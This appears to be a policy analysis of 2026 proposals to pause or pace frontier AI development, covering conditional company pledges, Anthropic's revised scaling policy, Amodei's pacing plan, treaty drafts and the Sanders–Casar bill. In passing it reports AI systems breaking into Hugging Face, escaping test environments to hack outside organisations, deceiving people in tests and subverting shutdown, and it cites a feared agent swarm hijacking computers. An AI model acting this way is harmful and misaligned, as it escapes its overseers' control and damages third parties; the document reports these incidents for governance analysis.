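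A penalty for racing alone can make pausing the better choice in the second example. If a company that races while its rival pauses loses f, and p is the probability that the rival pauses, racing is worth 2 + (3 − f)p, and pausing is better when f × p > 1. Any penalty above 1 is enough for a company that is sure its rival will pause, but a company that is only 80% sure needs a penalty above 1.25. A penalty of 2 brings back the 50% threshold. If inspectors would catch only half of the cheats, these penalties have to double.

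The rival could impose part of the penalty itself by starting to train again. A company that cheated would then get 5 in the first period and 2 in the next, a total of 7, whereas it would get 8 by keeping its promise for both periods. This threat works only if the rival notices quickly and can still catch up. If AI systems come to design their own successors, a company with a head start might never lose it.

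The word "credibly" does not specify who would enforce the pause. In March, Trazzi said that "we can enforce this" once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026). It is unclear who "we" would be, since a protest group cannot fine a company such as Google. The companies could write penalties into a contract, but competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law, so governments would probably have to take part. Enforcement would also require a way to detect secret training runs, which is a separate technical problem.

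The wording also lets every company keep training without breaking its word, if each has promised to pause only when the others do. A commenter on *You should come to the AI protest* preferred to read the demand as a "self-ratifying commitment". Promises that took effect once every lab had made one would avoid the deadlock, and the campaigners could easily rewrite the demand to specify this.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

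Anthropic once made a stronger promise than the one the protesters want. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this version committed the company, regardless of what competitors were doing, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

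Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the example, this is the fear of getting a payoff of 1. The company also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

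In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time laboratory trials finished, stronger models were available. The company also said that the federal government had made little progress on safety, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

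The new policy still has an appendix of conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. These promises do not cover the race that the protesters describe, in which several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, dated July 2026.

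The appendix is closer to the protesters' demand than they seem to have noticed. If every other lab stopped, Anthropic would soon be in the lead, and its policy would then commit it to delay until it could show that the risk was contained. However, Anthropic itself would judge whether it had shown this well enough.

Critics focused mostly on what the change implied about company promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. They asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The organisers of the March protest wrote that the company had "quietly dropped" its pledge. They are right that Anthropic dropped it, but "quietly" is unfair because the company published its reasons the same day.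 Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, which the board approves after consulting a trust. An executive who had only posted a promise of a conditional pause on X could withdraw it even more easily.

OpenAI has made a comparable pledge to pause development at the "critical" level of its own policy until it has better controls. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, several outside safety experts thought the incident might have reached that level. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident was critical. The pledge may have influenced the company's partial halt after the break-in, but outsiders could not tell.

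In June 2026 Anthropic again moved closer to the demand. Its in-house institute wrote, in a post that Sloan quotes, that the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would apply only once systems existed to verify a pause worldwide and to stop a bad actor from secretly getting ahead. An expectation is weaker than a commitment, but the institute did specify what would make a rival's pause credible and promised to help build the systems.

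### What the companies' staff asked of Washington

"Pacing the Frontier", the statement that Amodei and other industry figures signed, took up the same theme. It came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On the first day 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later put the number at 1,324. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and included two of Anthropic's co-founders and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement.

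The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The statement therefore does little to show support for the protesters' demand, but it is good evidence that people inside the companies think voluntary restraint by one lab would not work.

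The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the objections. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of the signatories are employees who cannot stop their companies, but Amodei is a chief executive. He argues that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful rivals. That is a reasonable answer to Sinofsky, but it doesn't explain why Amodei has not promised to stop if the others do, since the promise would require nothing of him until then.

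The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort, and they agreed that no company or country would slow down alone. The question is harder for the protesters, because if a promise to pause depends on every major lab in the world, any one of the Chinese labs can block the pause by refusing to join. Other critics suspected established companies of trying to shut out newcomers. A pause would stop newcomers from catching up, but it would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead.

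The protesters would also need Meta to pause, but its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. On the day Zhao's signature became public, Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". Because each company would pause only if every rival did, a refusal by Zuckerberg would release the others from their commitment to pause.

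Employees could also make a conditional promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop working on model advancement for a set number of months if a minimum number of colleagues at every frontier lab sign the same pledge. Nobody would have to stop first, because the pledge would take effect only once enough people had signed. A website would publish running totals and keep the names secret until then. However, there is no risk-free way to check that someone works at a lab without alerting the employer. Foreign researchers who lost their jobs might have 60 days to find another visa sponsor, and researchers in China could face worse consequences.

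### Pacing instead of pausing

In September 2026, Amodei went further than the staff statement and called on the industry to slow down now. He worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents similar to the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm they have done so, but that it "does not mean halting model training".

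His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
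3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei rejected the protesters' demand but partly answered the question it leaves open, which is how one company would know whether another was keeping its word. Resident evaluators could tell them.

He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for such risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is about when to slow down, and someone who accepts it could still prefer a full pause now, because researchers could keep studying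 existing models during one.

Altman had already told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the staff statement. When Amodei's essay came out, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He said OpenAI would bring in resident evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk did too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. His approach would allow the research that the protesters most want to stop.

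The communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's position in the race also matters for the conditional pause. The example gives both companies the same payoffs, but a real pause would keep the leader in first place and the others behind it, so a company in fourth place might value a joint pause at much less than 4.

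In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever stopped believing that AI could be safe. Instead of a pause, he proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.

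This is hard to reconcile with the June statement by his company's institute that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. Perhaps he meant only a pause under present conditions. But if he does consider a joint pause undesirable, the promise carries a risk for him, because he might have to keep it. The protesters assume that executives would like to stop together but cannot. Amodei, who has said more in favour of slowing down than any of his rivals, seems to want all the companies to continue, but more slowly.

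### From chief executives to governments

The protesters changed their demand during 2026. In March they wanted each chief executive to commit to a pause "if every other lab does the same". SFist's reporter objected that this would include every Chinese company, which seemed impossible. By July the protesters had added the word "credibly" and specified every major lab "in the world". Trazzi's announcement of the July march added "(and China)" to the list of those who would have to stop.

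His group was by then also calling for an international agreement. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* relays a San Francisco Chronicle account in which researchers would move from larger models to narrower applications and safety, which partly explains what companies should do during a pause. Its figure of "over 200" suggests that the July crowd was smaller than the 400 reported in Financial Express.

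On 17 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay appeared, the campaign marched past the companies' offices to City Hall. The organisers wanted a global treaty to limit the capabilities of advanced AI, and they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency, Africanews reported. They also urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen protesters. San Francisco could not bind laboratories outside the city, including those in China, so a declaration would mainly have put pressure on other governments.

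Trazzi said that industry leaders had asked the US government to regulate AI, but it had refused. Some of his allies had wanted a treaty from the start. When PauseAI marched in London in February to demand that chief executives back a pause, it described their support as the first step towards binding international regulation (PauseAI, 2026).

By 14 November, when about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, the protesters were mainly addressing governments. They demanded that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week, negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* quotes Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, as saying that OpenAI would take the lead if Anthropic alone slowed down, and China would if the United States alone did. Governments could impose the penalty that the companies' promises lack, but Trump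 had already rejected Amodei's slowdown in September, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

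## A worldwide pause under a treaty and an international agency

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Campaigners and researchers have therefore proposed worldwide pauses, but they disagree about when a pause should begin and who should run it.

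### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI has revised its proposal several times. In the version of October 2024, the plan runs as follows:

1. National leaders meet at a summit to negotiate.
2. They agree on a treaty, which every member state of the United Nations signs.
3. Under the treaty they set up an AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency approves new training runs above a certain size, and tests models before it approves their deployment, meaning their release to users.

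Under PauseAI's proposal, developers could train a general-purpose model more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety could be guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or if its developers expected it to be more capable than GPT-4. The proposal exempted narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images.

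Ordinary models are now far more capable than GPT-4, so the capability test would cover almost any general-purpose model worth training today. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It is under both numerical limits but clearly better than GPT-4, so its developer would have needed a safety guarantee. PauseAI chose GPT-4 as the benchmark when that model was close to the frontier. The same test would now halt most of the industry's training, including cheap replacements for mid-range models, which is a much bigger request than the one in the 2023 letter.

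In February 2025 PauseAI changed its threshold from a comparison with GPT-4 to a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about that, so the threshold hardly moved. An exam score is easier to check than whether a model is "more powerful", although a developer could train a model to do badly on the exam.

The 2024 text also has a much lower limit than the trillion-parameter one. Training runs above a certain model size would need the agency's approval, and the text gives one billion parameters as an example of that size. By the usual formula, training a one-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, could do this in less than five days. University groups train models like this, so the agency would have to examine many harmless projects or quickly raise the limit.

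PauseAI wants approvals rather than a complete ban. Some critics argue that researchers can learn to make AI safe only by building it in small steps, so a total halt would leave the problem unsolved until somebody careless broke the pause. PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* gives this as one reason for letting certain training runs go ahead.

By February 2025 three AI summits had produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI had lost patience with ordinary diplomacy. It wanted a new way of making treaties that would be fast, have the support of all countries and give no single country a veto. It also called the involvement of the United States and China "crucial". These demands are hard to combine, because if a treaty is useless without the United States, the United States can block it by refusing to join.

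A version of PauseAI's proposal dated April 2026 adds a different kind of veto, which would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman AI system even if it was safe. They could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. Countries with no AI industry of their own would gain some bargaining power over a technology that might otherwise belong to one or two states.

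### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The IAEA has been a popular model from the start. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) noted that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had expressed support for a similar body for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, the agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with some 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Governments will evidently let foreign inspectors into a sensitive industry if they think the alternative is worse.

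But PauseAI's agency would have powers that the IAEA lacks. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but each country's own regulator decides whether a reactor may be built. An agency that could refuse permission for a training run in California would take over a kind of decision that governments have kept for themselves even in nuclear power.

The nuclear bargain was also easier on the leading powers than a pause would be. It let five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members promised not to acquire any. A pause would mainly restrict the two countries that are ahead in AI.

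The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record by the standards of arms control, and 191 states have joined it. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but they do not think a similar record would be enough for superintelligence, because there might be no chance to recover from a single failure. Someone who thinks superintelligence is less deadly could accept a treaty that works as well as the nuclear one.

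### The limits in the November 2025 draft

PauseAI's British organisers generally leave drafting treaties to other groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher and his co-authors work there, and their draft treaty of November 2025 has fifteen articles. They would keep the halt in place until superintelligence can be made safe, which could take decades.

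| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much by further training. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships they had already built.

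The treaty would also require any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a facility that its government had declared and inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Companies would keep ownership of their chips and could still use them to run existing models.

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a developer might get half of that in practice. Sixteen of them then manage 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which gives

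10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone cheating with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could complete a small run without approval, but a banned run would take them a long time.

Each country would have 120 days to find all its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. This looks too short even by the drafters' own estimates. In an appendix, they expect governments to register the biggest data centres on the first day but to need until the second year to register clusters of around 16 chips.

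### Why the drafters would restrict research

A limit on computation gets weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. The amount needed for a given level of ability has been falling to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today (3^4.2 ≈ 100). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth almost two years of ordinary progress.

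Scher and colleagues would therefore ban or control research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Each government would keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the prohibited areas, and American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in those areas. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers between them, although some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

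Their precedent for restricting research is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. However, that law protected knowledge from a secret wartime project, whereas universities all over the world already teach how to train a language model. The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it. They had little choice, because by their own figures the other limits would not last without this one.

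PauseAI also wants to limit the publication of more efficient methods, but as a long-term policy. In 2024 it compared this to governments banning illegal pornography. By April 2026 it was citing biosecurity, where scientists hold back some dangerous results. That comparison is better and probably more persuasive to scientists.

### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would form an Executive Council and could admit other countries to it later. A Coalition Technical Body would handle inspections and research controls. The council would appoint a director-general to lead the body for four years. Either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

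Other members would have little say. They could recommend amendments, but the council could change the agreement without their consent. An earlier draft of the agreement is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Under Article III of that draft, a conference of all the members would set policy, adopt the budget and elect the council. Scher and his co-authors dropped this arrangement so that the council could act quickly, and because they think no agreement will work unless it suits the US and Chinese governments.

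They are probably right about that, but a country such as India or France would have to accept rules that two rivals could rewrite. Its main reward for joining would be access to AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to outsiders.

If one member suspected another of cheating, the response could escalate as follows:

1. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
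2. The council can order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the government must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, members can take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

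The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory and a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the drafters took the idea of challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's own council vote to stop it. American and Chinese inspectors would still be present at each other's declared sites, and both countries would use spies to look for undeclared ones. But if the spies found something and the accused government denied it, the council could do nothing. The other government would have to choose between imposing its own sanctions, attacking a nuclear power and leaving the agreement.

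Military action is the most controversial part. A member that attacked would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was over, and other members would promise not to retaliate. That promise would not bind a country that had never signed, even though it could be a target. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, defends limited military action, and even war if the other country escalates, on the grounds that the human race is at stake. This follows if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but someone who puts the risk at 1% might reasonably fear the war more.

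### A treaty that starts without a pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a milder treaty. Scholefield and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the danger of human extinction. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, companies could continue to develop more powerful models after governments signed. National AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during development. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that work on it stopped.

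The treaty would also require outside audits of each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one used. The proposal doesn't give a figure for the computation threshold. Earlier proposals for international agreements suggested thresholds from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (PauseAI).

The condition makes the treaty much easier to sign. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can join because it expects never to have to stop anything, while one that fears extinction can join because it expects a pause soon. They need to agree on who will judge the risk, but not on how large it is today. PauseAI and MIRI, by contrast, ask a sceptical president to make a large sacrifice immediately to avert a danger he may not believe in.

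But the disagreement would return when the institutes had to decide what was unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues give an example of a numerical limit, the American goal for nuclear reactors of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade comes to about 1% a year, a hundred times the reactor goal. His figure covers AI as a whole rather than one model. Even so, an institute that believed it and held AI to the reactor standard would call for a pause immediately, while one that dismissed such estimates might never do so.

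The proposal is also ambiguous about whether the institutes should stop a model when they are in doubt. They "should be convinced" that it does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that they should stop it. But the pause comes only if they "determine" that it does pose one, which suggests the opposite. The institutes would often be in doubt. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and Anthropic had similar trouble with its biology tests. The choice between the two wordings could therefore matter more than the compute threshold.

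The institutes belong to governments that are racing each other. Scholefield and her co-authors note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. The Americans would then depend on a Chinese institute's assessment of a Chinese model. China had no single official institute when the proposal came out, although researchers had identified five organisations doing similar work.

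MIRI's researchers object to waiting at all because they think nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a limit on training comes too late once someone has trained a dangerous one. Inspectors would then also have to monitor how people use existing models, they add, which is harder than detecting a large training run.

This argument now applies to MIRI's own draft agreement. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers judged that people could safely keep using the models of the time, because running them would not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. By November 2026, METR thought that AI was responsible for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. If METR is right, an agreement that let people use today's models unsupervised would allow some of the work that the drafters want to stop. They foresaw that a delay would make monitoring harder.

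### Joining, vetoes, decisions and penalties

The proposals differ as much over power as over technical limits.

| | PauseAI | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | All UN members | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | Any state, but it must include the United States and China |
| Who has a veto | Since 2025, no single country over the treaty. In 2026, a large coalition over the deployment of superhuman AI | The United States and China, over nearly everything | Not specified |
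| Who decides on a training run | The international agency | American and Chinese inspectors together, between the two limits | Developers, unless the safety institutes find the risk unacceptable |
| Who punishes | No penalties in the 2024 and 2025 versions | The council and individual members, up to military strikes | Each state enforces the rules at home; no penalty for a state that does not |

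PauseAI's plan is the fairest to small countries and the hardest to bring about. If each of the 193 UN members were 99% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all would sign would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. The real odds could be better because leaders influence one another, but requiring every signature would make every country worth bribing or bullying. PauseAI sensibly corrected this in 2025 by insisting that no single country should have a veto.

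MIRI's draft is the only one of the three that seriously addresses how to respond to a country that breaks the rules, and it is also the most frightening. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by contrast, if an American institute found a model unacceptable and the president ignored the finding, the other members would have no agreed response. Such a treaty would be easy to break, which is partly why a government would readily sign it.

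### "Treaties take years"

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991, and it took effect only in 1994. Talks of the same length that began now would end in 2035, eight years after the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher.

PauseAI concedes that normal treaties take years and that there may not be enough time, so it wants a new procedure. It does not explain what would persuade governments to adopt one. Its organisers have also become more flexible about whether the treaty must come first. Da Rui and Fournes describe their demand as a pause "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty", so some countries could stop before the treaty was ready.

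MIRI's researchers reply that governments could begin with smaller steps. They describe one sequence, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before making the full agreement. The sequence has no dates, and companies could continue to race until the last step. The early stages would build trust, but someone who expects superintelligence within two years would see little time for them.

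Diplomats have sometimes negotiated treaties much faster. The last round of talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty took less than two weeks in July 1963, and the treaty was in force by October. But governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and they saved time by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect. A quick AI treaty might likewise cover large data centres and leave out research.

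MIRI's *The Coalition* collects examples of enemies who became allies. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the Soviet Union joined Britain and the United States against Germany. These alliances show that governments can put aside deep hostility, but each alliance fought a visible enemy. An AI treaty would require governments to give up something that each hopes will make it stronger.

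Scholefield and colleagues recommend that countries start with domestic measures that need no treaty, such as security audits and compulsory reports of harm caused by AI. They expect the public to respond more readily to actual harm than to warnings. Other scholars they review would give up on a treaty for now and work through voluntary standards and existing bodies such as the G7. That would be quicker, but a company could ignore a voluntary standard as soon as a rival did.

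Outside analysts doubt that time is the main obstacle. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies through an international agreement because it can regulate them itself. It also sees verification as a problem for China, and thinks that lasting rules may emerge only from a crisis. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, calls a slowdown triggered by agreed risk thresholds the most thoughtful version of a pause, but says that even this is losing ground to geopolitics.

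If the analysts are right about a crisis, the advocates' best reply is that a treaty text should exist before it happens. MIRI's researchers say they want something ready for rapid adoption when leaders change their minds. This is a good reason to write drafts and train inspectors now. However, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not lead to a treaty, and nobody knows how bad an incident would have to be to lead to one.

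PauseAI says it demonstrated outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 February 2026 to ask the EU to open negotiations on a global treaty. The EU could host a conference, but it could not make American or Chinese companies pause. PauseAI has also said since at least 2024 that individual countries, above all the United States, can and should pause immediately. By its own reasoning, a pause by one country could not last long unless others joined, but only one legislature would need to agree to it.

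## A national freeze until a regulator is in place

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI nationwide until a new federal department had its staff and had written safety rules.

At present, AI companies can keep training while Congress argues, so they have little reason to want a law soon. Under the bill's temporary freeze, they could not train their next big models until the rules existed, so they would want officials to finish them. Drug companies are in a similar position because they cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. AI companies would still lobby for weak rules, but they would gain nothing by preventing rules altogether.

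The sponsors justified stopping now by citing a series of accidents. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from external evaluators' test environments and got into the systems of three organisations, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a badly configured test gave it internet access.

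The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also quoted old pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards. It presented the bill as a way to make the companies keep those pledges. This is only partly fair, because the companies promised to stop under certain conditions, whereas the bill would stop them all regardless of their safeguards. Anthropic had also withdrawn its pledge in February.

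### What would count as superintelligence

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text of the bill defines a system as a superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds that overthrowing the federal government would count as disempowerment.

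The first definition had been broader three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. The term usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. If Brockman was right, the early definition would have banned Astra.

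The new wording sets a higher bar, but it does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. Existing models outperform an average person at many written tasks, but it is less clear that they outperform leading specialists in most fields. This matters because the bill bans deployment as well as development, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If the standard is an average person, officials might have to destroy models that people use every day. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes lists a legally defensible definition among the things the bill still needs.

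Officials would find the second definition hard to apply, because directly testing whether a system can destroy humanity would be too dangerous. The drafters therefore added a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Casar also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

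It is less clear what would happen to a system with one of these characteristics. Casar said the bill would ban such systems, but according to Stan, the section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Researchers have seen existing models deceive people in tests, so a literal ban on any system capable of deception could take most chatbots off the market. The sponsors probably intend something milder. In their summary, the department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that a company could repair a model instead of scrapping it. But a repair would rely on methods for controlling AI that the companies themselves say are not yet good enough.

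### What the pause would stop

The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, far more than a university group would use. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes that many operations. Ten thousand H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in a little under twelve days. The threshold is the same one PauseAI used in 2024 and ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

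Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. Models already on sale would presumably stay in use.

Developers could still train models using just under the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would not count as advanced. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to a third each year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, then after two years a run just below the threshold would produce a model as good as one that needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The largest training runs of 2025 used several times more than that. A two-year freeze would therefore hold back the leading companies while smaller ones closed part of the gap. A much longer freeze would need a lower threshold.

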